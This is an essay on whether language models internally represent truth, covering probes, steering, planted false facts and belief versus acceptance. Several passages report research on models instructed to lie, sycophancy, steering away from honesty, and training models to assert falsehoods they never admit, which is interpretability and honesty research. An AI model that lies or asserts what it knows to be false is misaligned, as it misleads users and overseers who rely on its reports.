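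Natural examples may be scarce, because when most of the text is wrong about something, a model can get it right only by relying on other evidence. An experimenter could create such a case, much as researchers already plant false facts in models by further training. Suppose 80% of the documents in a training set that locate an invented town place it in Norway and 20% place it in Chile. Other documents describe the town's currency, climate and railway connections, which fit only Chile. A model whose marker favoured Chile, and which used that marker to answer new questions about the town, would be tracking more than how often a claim appears.

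A sceptic could reply that the marker tracks agreement with the training text as a whole, including the railway timetables. The rival explanation then becomes something like "the marker tracks what is best supported by all the available evidence", which is no longer much simpler than what people do when they try to work out what is true.

### The verdict on the five tests

| Test | Verdict | Main evidence |
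|---|---|---|
| New topics | Not tested in the small models | Each learned a single relation, though the mechanism should in principle work for others |
| New sentence forms | Mixed, and tested only with refitted probes | Typos, odd word order and translation weakened the probes, while negation did not |
| Separation from rival properties | Not passed for frequency or familiarity | In the toy data, true and frequent are the same property, and error detectors did poorly on familiar falsehoods |
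| Use by the model | Passed in the toy model; some evidence in Llama-3-8B | The same signal lowers the toy model's confidence after a false pair, and steering Llama towards truth made correct answers likelier after false sentences |
| True versus believed | Not tested | The training sequences have no speakers, so nobody in them can be mistaken |

This doesn't weaken the information claim, because a marker of frequent pairings is a good guide to truth wherever most of the text is right. But the evidence for the general representation claim is incomplete on the third test. The transfer from sums to cities makes a crude frequency account hard to believe, but no experiment has yet compared a well-known truth with a more frequent falsehood to show which one the marker tracks.

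## Whether models use what the probes find

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a street map of Toronto to explain why carrying information isn't enough to make something a representation. The map carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it, but visitors don't use the information about the ink to find their way around. A language model's activations could likewise carry information about truth that has no effect on the model's answers.

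*Correctness Is a Direction* may have found information in models' activations that the models weren't using to answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, five small models gave the right answer the highest probability only 29% to 40% of the time. The answer whose activations lay furthest along a direction fitted on 50 labelled questions was right 72% to 81% of the time. But a probe fitted on 50 labelled questions can also pick up how right answers in this set tend to be worded, so part of the difference may come from the labels.

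A probe can show that a model's activations contain information without showing that the model uses it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classifier from *Truth is Universal*, which read activations at layer 12, and infers that the model is determining whether a statement is true by that stage. The classifier shows only that someone could determine this from those activations. David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the objection that such correlations are easy to find.

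Steering is the direct way to check whether a model uses what a probe finds, and animal researchers can rarely do anything like it. A brain scanner records activity without altering it. Experimenters can stimulate an animal's neurons, but nobody knows which pattern would make a chimpanzee think that its rival had seen the food. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out that researchers can precisely measure and manipulate a language model's internal operations.

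Experiments on a small model trained on the board game Othello give convincing evidence that a model uses what probes find. The model was trained only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3". Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that probes could nevertheless use its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Researchers then changed the activations so that a probe classified a square as the other colour, and the model's predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. A push towards one particular move couldn't explain this, because the legal moves depend on the whole position.

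### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets out three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property. Its activations must carry information about the property, the model must use this information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

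The information condition is the easiest to meet. Yetman, who has a similar condition, measures information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H is entropy, the quantity that Young and Wasserman used for the pigeons' displays. Suppose X is whether a statement is true, Y is a probe's verdict, and half the statements are true, so that H(X) is 1 bit. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both true and false statements, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the verdict carries 0.53 bits. A probe that is wrong 90% of the time carries just as much, because reversing its verdicts makes them right 90% of the time. A probe that is right 60% of the time carries only 0.03 bits, but this still meets Yetman's condition because it is more than zero.

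Not every kind of use meets the use condition. A person can soak up spilled milk with a map without using the information on it. For Yetman, a system exploits the information a state carries only if its behaviour depends on the state in a way that fits the state's content. So it isn't enough that shifting a model's activations changes its answer; the answer has to change as it would if the model now took a different statement to be true.

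Behaviour doesn't have to be successful to show that a model uses a representation. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will get lost, but is still using the map. Similarly, a model could use an accurate marker of truth to choose convincing lies.

Misrepresentation matters because, if error were impossible, a frog's fly-detecting state that also responded to bees would correctly represent "fly or bee". Researchers can look for such errors in a language model by comparing a probe's mistakes with the model's answers. Suppose a probe scores "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, and the model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital. The model's internal marker of truth may be wrong, and that error may explain the answer. If the model answers "Canberra", the probe more likely misread the activations or found a marker of something else, such as popular opinion.

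### Mendozza and Søgaard's four results

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief to one set of experiments. They fitted weighted-sum probes to the main activations passed from layer to layer and to the outputs of single attention heads.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes the usual control, which is to fit a second probe to random labels, much as Azaria and Mitchell did. If the real probe scores 95% and the control probe 55%, the 40-point difference suggests that the activations contain something systematic. If the control probe scores 90%, the real probe is probably just good at memorising. The control can't show whether the probe has found truth or a rival property such as majority opinion, because those properties are as systematic as truth.

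| Condition | Result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong in large models | A marker of common opinion or frequent text would also be accurate |
| Coherence | Moderate across models | The inconsistency could lie in the model or in the probe |
| Uniformity | Directions were consistent across subjects after training on varied data | The probe might combine several narrower markers |
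| Use | Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour | The change might not be the one that a change of belief would produce |

To test coherence, Mendozza and Søgaard used calibrated probes, meaning that about 80% of the statements a probe scores at 0.8 are true. Without calibration, the scores wouldn't be probabilities, so it would mean little if the scores for a statement and its negation added up to 1.3. Moderate coherence doesn't defeat the case for belief, because Herrmann and Levinstein treat their conditions as matters of degree and people's beliefs are also somewhat inconsistent.

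The uniformity result has the same weakness as Ying and colleagues' joint probe, which only leaving whole subjects out of training could remove.

Mendozza and Søgaard found their results particularly encouraging for single attention heads. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) had earlier fitted a truth probe to every head in a model and found that many did no better than chance, while a small share stood out. With so many probes, some will stand out by luck. If a model has 1,024 heads and each has a 5% chance of passing some threshold by accident, about 51 will pass, so researchers need to confirm the best heads on fresh statements.

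Even a head that passes may not affect the output. *COMPASS* (2026) looked for heads that affect whether a model's reasoning reaches the right answer. Many heads carried a readable signal of correctness, but the causal effect was concentrated in very few of them. Choosing heads by probe accuracy alone would therefore have included many that contribute little. Mendozza and Søgaard's evidence is stronger because they also steered along the directions their probes had found, so each direction had to affect the output as well as be readable by a probe.

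Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support the view that, on some standard philosophical accounts, models can hold propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or hoping that something is so. Their example is minimal functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and what it affects, and a minimal version sets few requirements for that role. If a state only has to track the facts, fit reasonably well with similar states and influence behaviour, the conclusion follows fairly directly from the four results, subject to the doubts in the table.

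Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations that satisfy five conditions drawn from leading theories of representation. But they think belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have these inconclusive. Even if a model has beliefs, it may still lack a concept of truth, unless Davidson was right that belief requires one.

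### What a steering experiment has to rule out

Any large enough shift in a model's activations will change its output, so researchers compare shifts along a truth direction with shifts of the same size in random directions. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) included a random baseline when it steered models away from agreeing with users, and also tested instructing the models to stay truthful.

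Random directions are a fairly weak control. In a model whose activations are lists of 4,096 numbers, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so a random shift barely moves the activations along any direction the model is known to use. A stronger control is a direction that the model uses but that isn't supposed to represent truth. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text was a control of this kind, and it was effective enough to cause concern.

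Steering can also damage a model's general performance. A steered model that starts to call true statements false may be malfunctioning, so researchers need to check how it does on unrelated tasks. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that steering against honesty reduced a model's honesty rate to 0% with little effect on tasks that involve no deception. In another experiment, disabling 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced its lying to the rate at which it made ordinary mistakes. These effects are well targeted, but they concern lying, and the disabled heads might carry the instruction to lie rather than the model's marker of truth.

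The hardest thing to rule out is a push towards a word. Suppose a researcher shifts the activations for "Paris is in Japan" towards truth and the model then answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. The shift may have changed what the model takes to be true, or it may have made "yes" more likely whatever the question. Different questions would separate the two:

| Question | Without steering | If steering only favours "yes" | If the model now takes the statement to be true |
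|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | Yes or no: no | Yes | Yes |
| Is the statement false? | Yes or no: yes | Yes | No |
| Which currency do people use in Paris? | Euros | Euros | Yen |

The falsehood question is the simplest to add. The currency question is closer to the Othello experiment, because it tests a consequence that the researcher never mentioned. A failure on the currency question would be harder to interpret, since a model can link Paris to the euro without relying on which country Paris is in.

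Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose another simple explanation, that steering strengthens whichever answer the model already gives a higher probability. They built a direction in Gemma-3-4B by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones, then steered along it on questions about social bias and safety. The same shift favoured the correct answer when that had originally been more probable, and the wrong answer when that had been.

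The answer that starts out more probable is predicted to have the larger gain, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after steering to its probability before. For example, steering might raise the right answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.7 and lower the wrong answer's from 0.4 to 0.3. If the right answer had started at 0.4 instead, steering would lower it to 0.3.

Their probes behaved similarly. Some were trained only on pairs of *wrong* answers, and learned to pick the one to which the model assigned the higher probability. On school science questions, these probes chose the correct answer 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, while ranking the answers by the average log probability of their words was right only 50% to 65% of the time. A probe can therefore appear to detect correct answers even if its training data contained none.

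Yu, Li and colleagues present this as evidence that researchers are not probing or steering concepts such as correctness. That is convincing if "correctness" means agreement with the answer key, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that these directions mark what the *model* takes to be true. A model that prefers a wrong answer may well take that answer to be true, in which case a marker of its degree of belief should favour the wrong answer too. Researchers could separate belief from preference by instructing the model to answer wrongly, as Kaiser and Enderby did with their probes, and seeing which answer the steering strengthens.

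Strengthening an existing preference also can't explain Marks and Tegmark's results, because their models had labelled the false translations "FALSE" and steering moved those labels most of the way to "TRUE". Strengthening a preference might explain the weak effect of Ying and colleagues' directions, which mostly adjusted how confident the model was.

### Truth cones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for truth directions by their effects on answers, instead of fitting probes first. They gave five models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 14 billion weights, simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" according to whether each statement was accurate. An algorithm then searched for directions that met three demands:

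- Adding the direction to the activations for a false statement makes the model answer "Yes".
- Removing it from the activations for a true statement makes the model answer "No".
- Neither the first 30 tokens of replies to ordinary requests nor their probabilities change much.

They searched for up to five such directions at right angles to one another. Together these define a cone, which contains every mixture of the directions with no negative amounts. If **b**₁ and **b**₂ are two of the directions, then 2**b**₁ + **b**₂ is in the cone and **b**₁ − **b**₂ is not. They drew 64 random mixtures from each cone and measured how often removing one turned a truthful answer into an untruthful one:

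| Model | One direction | Cone of three | Cone of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 67.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% (four); 27.1% (five) |

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues conclude that truth in the larger models has at least five dimensions. This would fit Ying and colleagues' finding that several perpendicular directions each separate true from false.

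But the search selected directions that flip "Yes" and "No", so finding some that do is unsurprising. A direction that encoded only "answer yes" would meet all three criteria. Adding it would produce "Yes", removing it could leave "No", and replies to most ordinary requests would hardly change because they need neither word. The directions also worked best at the final token, roughly 60% to 75% of the way through the layers, where the model may already be preparing its answer. Asking whether each statement is *false* would have been an easy and informative control.

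Mendozza and Søgaard's approach is better suited to the use test because it starts from information that a probe can read, then checks whether changing that information affects what the model does. A search that starts from the output may find a way to control the model that the model itself never uses.

### How far the evidence reaches

The truth-steering experiments by Marks and Tegmark, Ying and colleagues, and Yu, Bulusu and colleagues all used open models with at most 70 billion weights. Outsiders can't repeat them on the strongest commercial models of late 2026, because steering requires access to a model's activations.

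Steering can work in a large commercial model. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, released in 2024, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output, though at a strength that never occurs in normal use. It is also little evidence of whether such a model has a single marker for truth, because a bridge has a name and a recognisable appearance.

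### Belief or acceptance

Even a perfect steering result might not show whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take this distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose. A defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent, and plan the whole case around it, without believing it. The lawyer's acceptance is fairly coherent, covers many subjects and guides the lawyer's actions, so it could meet much the same conditions as a belief.

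Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, while acceptance can change with the stakes. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that researchers need to watch how a model behaves across many situations.

A probe fitted and tested only on isolated sentences can't distinguish belief from acceptance, but a researcher could read the same probe while varying the stakes. For example, the researcher could give a model the same evidence about whether a bridge is safe, once before it writes a short story and once before it advises a driver. If the probe's reading changed between the two tasks but not when only the wording changed, that would suggest acceptance. Researchers could then check the behavioural and internal evidence against each other.

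*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides some of the behavioural evidence. It treats a belief as a hidden quantity that any single output reflects imperfectly, and tests whether models act coherently on such beliefs when screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deception game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. It concludes that belief is a useful idea for predicting what highly capable models do in these settings. Steering a truth direction during one of these tasks would be a much harder test than flipping a "yes" to a "no". If steering made a model treat a patient's test result as false, its risk estimate and its screening decision should both change accordingly.

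## Telling what is true from what is believed

A marker of whatever a model accepts could pass four of the five tests. To accept a statement here means to take it as true, whether as a belief or, like Bratman's lawyer, for some purpose. A model accepts things about cities and chemistry, so such a marker would work on new topics. It could handle negation as well as the model does, and the model would use it to answer questions. It would also pass the controls for rival properties, because researchers test these on statements that the model judges correctly, where what is true and what the model accepts are the same.

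Even people can't show that they distinguish what is true from what they believe just by answering questions about the present. Suppose someone asks Ana whether the museum is open, and then whether she believes it is open. She will give the same answer to both, though she knows the questions are different. She shows that she understands the difference when she describes someone else's mistake, checks the museum's website in case she is wrong, or finds out that what she said yesterday was false.

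To show that it treats what it accepts as possibly mistaken, a model would have to detect a conflict between what it accepts and new evidence, revise its answer, and treat the old answer as false, not just out of date. Davidson saw this last step in the surprise of someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket and finds the pocket empty.

### Training models on false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately made models accept falsehoods. For each one, they started from a detailed description of a world in which it was true. They used language models to turn this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't constantly bring up the falsehood.

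One of their 24 false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model relied on the claim, they gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the claim by warning the model that its recent training had included a falsehood, asking it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

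Most of the planted facts survived all of this. When Slocum and colleagues put a false fact in a system prompt instead, the model used it in its work but often gave it up when challenged. Models were most likely to give up planted facts that contradict basic science or history. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

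Slocum and colleagues then fitted ordinary truth probes to the altered models, using uncontroversial general knowledge. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probes mostly scored the planted version as true and the version it replaced as false. So these probes don't detect what is true in the world. A person thoroughly deceived about baking would also take 450°F to be right, so this is no criticism of the model. The results also don't separate what the model accepts from what it has seen often, because the 40,000 documents made the false version common in its recent training.

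The probes also scored most false claims from the system prompt as true, even though the model readily abandoned them. The probes seem to respond to claims the model is currently assuming as well as to claims it would defend.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 ordinary facts, for a total of 60 subjects. They looked for a direction that would separate truths from falsehoods across 59 of the subjects, including the planted ones, and tested it on the remaining one.

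| Kind of planted falsehood | Example | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly |
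| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly |

When Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes, they found that it relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text is. The invented documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have responded to their tone rather than to any hidden knowledge in the model that the last two kinds were false. The planted true facts control for traces that all invented documents leave, but perhaps not for tone.

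The possible results of a planted-fact experiment therefore support different conclusions:

| Probe's verdict on the falsehood | Model's behaviour | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True | Relies on it and defends it | The probe tracks what the model accepts |
| True | Relies on it until someone objects | The probe tracks what the model is supposing |
| False | Asserts it anyway | The model asserts it without accepting it, or the probe detects some other difference |

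Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, produced the last combination. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent events, using two sets of example answers for each. For one set, they had instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they had given the model a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. They removed the instructions and the story before training, then measured how far the truth still outranked the falsehood:

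margin = (average probe score for true version − average for false version) / standard deviation on unrelated prompts

If the true version averaged 2, the false one 0.5, and scores on unrelated prompts had a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin would be 3. After training on answers that came from the story, most models had a margin below zero, meaning that the false version now scored higher than the true one. Margins tended to be higher after training on the instructed answers, though these models also asserted the falsehood.

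The larger the margin remained in the models with instructed answers, the more often those models gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions. Twelve facts is a small sample, and one of them didn't fit the pattern. Still, a probe that picked up only the wording of the statements would be unlikely to predict misaligned answers, so the margin probably helps to distinguish assertion from acceptance.

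In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a method that translates activations into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared often when an unaltered model processed text that asserted a falsehood. They mostly disappeared in a model trained on that falsehood, but still appeared for falsehoods it had not been trained on. Planting a fact therefore seems to change the model's assessment of it rather than conceal that assessment. Planting a single fact also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, including famous ones such as Hogwarts.

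### What a prompt takes for granted

A single sentence in a prompt can shift a probe's verdict as well. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models school science questions together with relevant facts. One question asked when New York has its shortest days, and the prompt added that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. The prompt called these premises either "correct" or "incorrect", then proposed an answer. The table gives the average scores from a weighted-sum probe on Llama 2 7B, which Schouten and colleagues had fitted on questions without premises:

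| What the prompt called the premises | Answers the premises support | Answers they contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The supported answers are also the right ones, so the difference between the columns could come from the model's prior knowledge. But prior knowledge can't explain the difference between the rows, where only the word "correct" or "incorrect" changes. If the model had evaluated the premises independently of the prompt, that word should have made no difference. In another model, OLMo-7B, post-training increased this tendency to accept the prompt's claims in the later layers.

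This could be reasonable, since readers also suppose things for the sake of a text. It is harder to justify that unrelated sentences, and even premises that Schouten and colleagues had scrambled into random characters, moved the probe's scores about as far as the real premises did. Fitting the probe on questions with premises roughly halved this effect. Gibberish changes neither what is true nor what anyone should accept, so part of the score must reflect something else. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones may do better.

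Schouten and colleagues also steered Llama 2 13B by shifting its activations for a premise towards falsehood. The score of an answer that the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the score of an answer that it contradicted rose. If the shift had just carried over into the next sentence, both scores should have fallen. This is good evidence that the model uses its assessment of one sentence when it assesses another. But a marker of what the model is supposing would behave in the same way.

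### What a user or a character believes

Models track other people's beliefs to some extent. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang, in which models processed short stories about people with true or false beliefs. Probes could detect both whether a statement was true in the story and whether the main character believed it. Steering the models along the directions found by the probes improved their answers to questions about beliefs. This is the kind of internal evidence needed for the fifth test, although the direction for the character's belief might record only what the character last saw, as in Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind.

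The best-known behavioural results seem less favourable. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on questions such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. The models averaged only 54.4% on first-person tasks, compared with 80.7% when the believer was someone else. Suzgun and colleagues also concluded that models lack a firm grasp of the link between knowledge and truth, which is that a person can't know something false, even though they can believe it.

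They later extended the work to 24 models and 13,000 questions in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives these averages:

| Measure | Models before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
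| Shortfall in acknowledging false first-person beliefs, compared with true ones | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| The same shortfall for third-person beliefs | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models handled Mary's false beliefs almost as well as her true ones, so their trouble with the user's false beliefs can't be explained by a general inability to separate belief from truth. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. Post-training probably encourages this, because a user who states a falsehood usually benefits from a correction.

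Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open models, including several from the Qwen 3.5 family. In about 43% of a sample of written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, they answered correctly in 25% of these cases and 76% of the others. For false claims introduced with "I believe" and similar phrases, instructing the models not to fact-check raised accuracy from 48.3% to 80.7%, while instructing them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%.

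The models were evidently answering a different question much of the time. Their accuracy also depended on how the belief was worded. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt", where models did 14 points better on false claims. A fixed inability to represent false beliefs wouldn't produce this variation.

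But success on these questions is weak evidence too. The correct answer is always yes, and the question repeats the statement, so a model can succeed by matching the words. Farquhar and colleagues' probes may have followed Alice's opinion similarly. Forbidding fact-checking may also have made the models more likely to answer yes to any question. Nguyen and Salim checked that the order of the options wasn't responsible, but they included no questions whose correct answer was no.

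Nguyen and Salim controlled for a bias towards yes in a second experiment, in which they reduced a model's attention to the claim while it answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in acknowledging false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy in rejecting the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed little or no consistent improvement. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the closed commercial models.

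Better questions would require the model to infer the belief, as in the story of Ben and his keys, and the correct answer would sometimes be "no". But even a perfect score would only be evidence that the model can recognize other people's mistakes. It could accurately track what Ben and Mary believe without distinguishing what it accepts itself from what is true.

### Detecting and repairing an error

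In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) separates having content from being able to correct it. A model's internal states might well be about museums, and be true or false of them, even if nothing that happens at a museum can now affect the model's answers. Reynolds calls the ability to detect and repair a fresh error "corrective control", and proposes five conditions for it. Suppose a burst pipe closed the museum this morning, and a chatbot has just told a visitor that it is open:

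| Condition | In the museum case |
|---|---|
| Relevant changes reach the system | The chatbot can load the museum's current web page |
| The system can detect a discrepancy | It can compare the page with its answer |
| The check is independent | The page doesn't repeat the outdated text behind the answer |
| The discrepancy is specific enough to guide a response | The page shows that the building is closed, not just that something has changed |
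| The system can act on it | The chatbot can correct its answer in time |

A model without tools or new input fails the first condition, because its weights stopped changing before the pipe burst. Its training text contains the results of past corrections, such as revised textbooks, and Reynolds accepts that these make many of its answers reliable. A search tool gives the whole system corrective control over facts the tool can reach. If the system also stores its corrections, it can use them in later conversations. Sampling several answers and choosing the most common one doesn't give it this control, since they may all be based on the same outdated text.

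An experiment by Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, shows why an independent check is needed. They trained a small model to read "at most 7" as "less than 7". The model then wrote exercises and programs to solve them, answered the exercises itself, and trained on the answers that matched an answer key. When the key came from running the model's own programs, it contained the misreading in all 431 exercises they checked in the first round of one run. After three rounds, the model still gave the right answer at most 3% of the time on cases where the misreading mattered. When the key came from programs written by an unaltered copy of the model, the trained model was right 23% to 58% of the time.

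Even then, the model didn't learn exactly what "at most" means. In the list 3, 5, 7, 9, three numbers are at most 7, but misreading "at most" as "less than" gives two. The better key taught the model to count the 7. But in lists that don't contain the limit, such as 3, 5, 9, the model increasingly counted the 9. After three rounds, it made this kind of error in 18% to 38% of answers, on questions where the original misreading would have given the right count. A test containing only the cases that the better key corrected would not have revealed these errors.

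Chauhan and colleagues also gave the model a second misreading, which it followed in at least 99% of its answers. Training with the better key barely changed this in one six-round run, because under this procedure the model learns only from exercises it sometimes gets right. In another run, the model eventually abandoned the misreading.

By Allen's criteria, a creature with a concept can detect some of its own errors in classifying things and learn from them. Chauhan's model learned from its errors, but they were identified with an answer key rather than by the model. A coding agent comes closer to meeting the criteria when it runs a program, finds the fault behind a failed test and fixes it, because the agent itself compares its work with an independent result. Whether a system can correct itself therefore depends partly on its tools and feedback.

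An AI system's ability to detect and correct its errors doesn't settle whether it has a concept of truth. An autopilot detects and corrects deviations from its course without any such concept. A prisoner who gets no outside news can't correct an outdated belief about who governs the country, but still understands that the belief may be false. Corrective control is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a concept of truth, though it gives researchers more chances to look for signs of one.

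One sign that a system can tell what is true from what it believes would be an ability to monitor what it accepts. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on questions with a misleading suggestion, such as that the capital of France is New York. The researchers measured how often they could decode each rival answer, "Paris" or "New York", from a model's activations while it reasoned. After some labelled examples, the models could often report which answer was dominant in their activations, at rates well above chance. A model needs some access of this kind to doubt what it accepts, but it could report that "Paris" is the stronger answer without recognising that this answer could be wrong.

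Researchers could test for that recognition by correcting a model in two ways. Suppose the model accepts a planted claim that the museum is open and repeats it on Monday. On Tuesday, it consults a reliable record, which shows in one condition that the museum closed a month ago and in the other that it closed that morning. Both records should lead the model to answer that the museum is closed, but only the first shows that Monday's answer was false. A system that only replaced old information with new would treat the two cases alike.

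A capable chat model would probably sort these cases correctly in its answers, because this requires little more than comparing dates. It would then functionally distinguish an error from a change in the world. Researchers would still need to check whether the truth marker inside the model makes the same distinction. If it does, its score for "The museum was open on Monday" should fall in the first condition and stay high in the second.

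A harder version would borrow from the goggles test. The model would first learn, by checking its own answers, that one of two unfamiliar databases is unreliable. It would then have to predict what false belief another agent will form after consulting that database.
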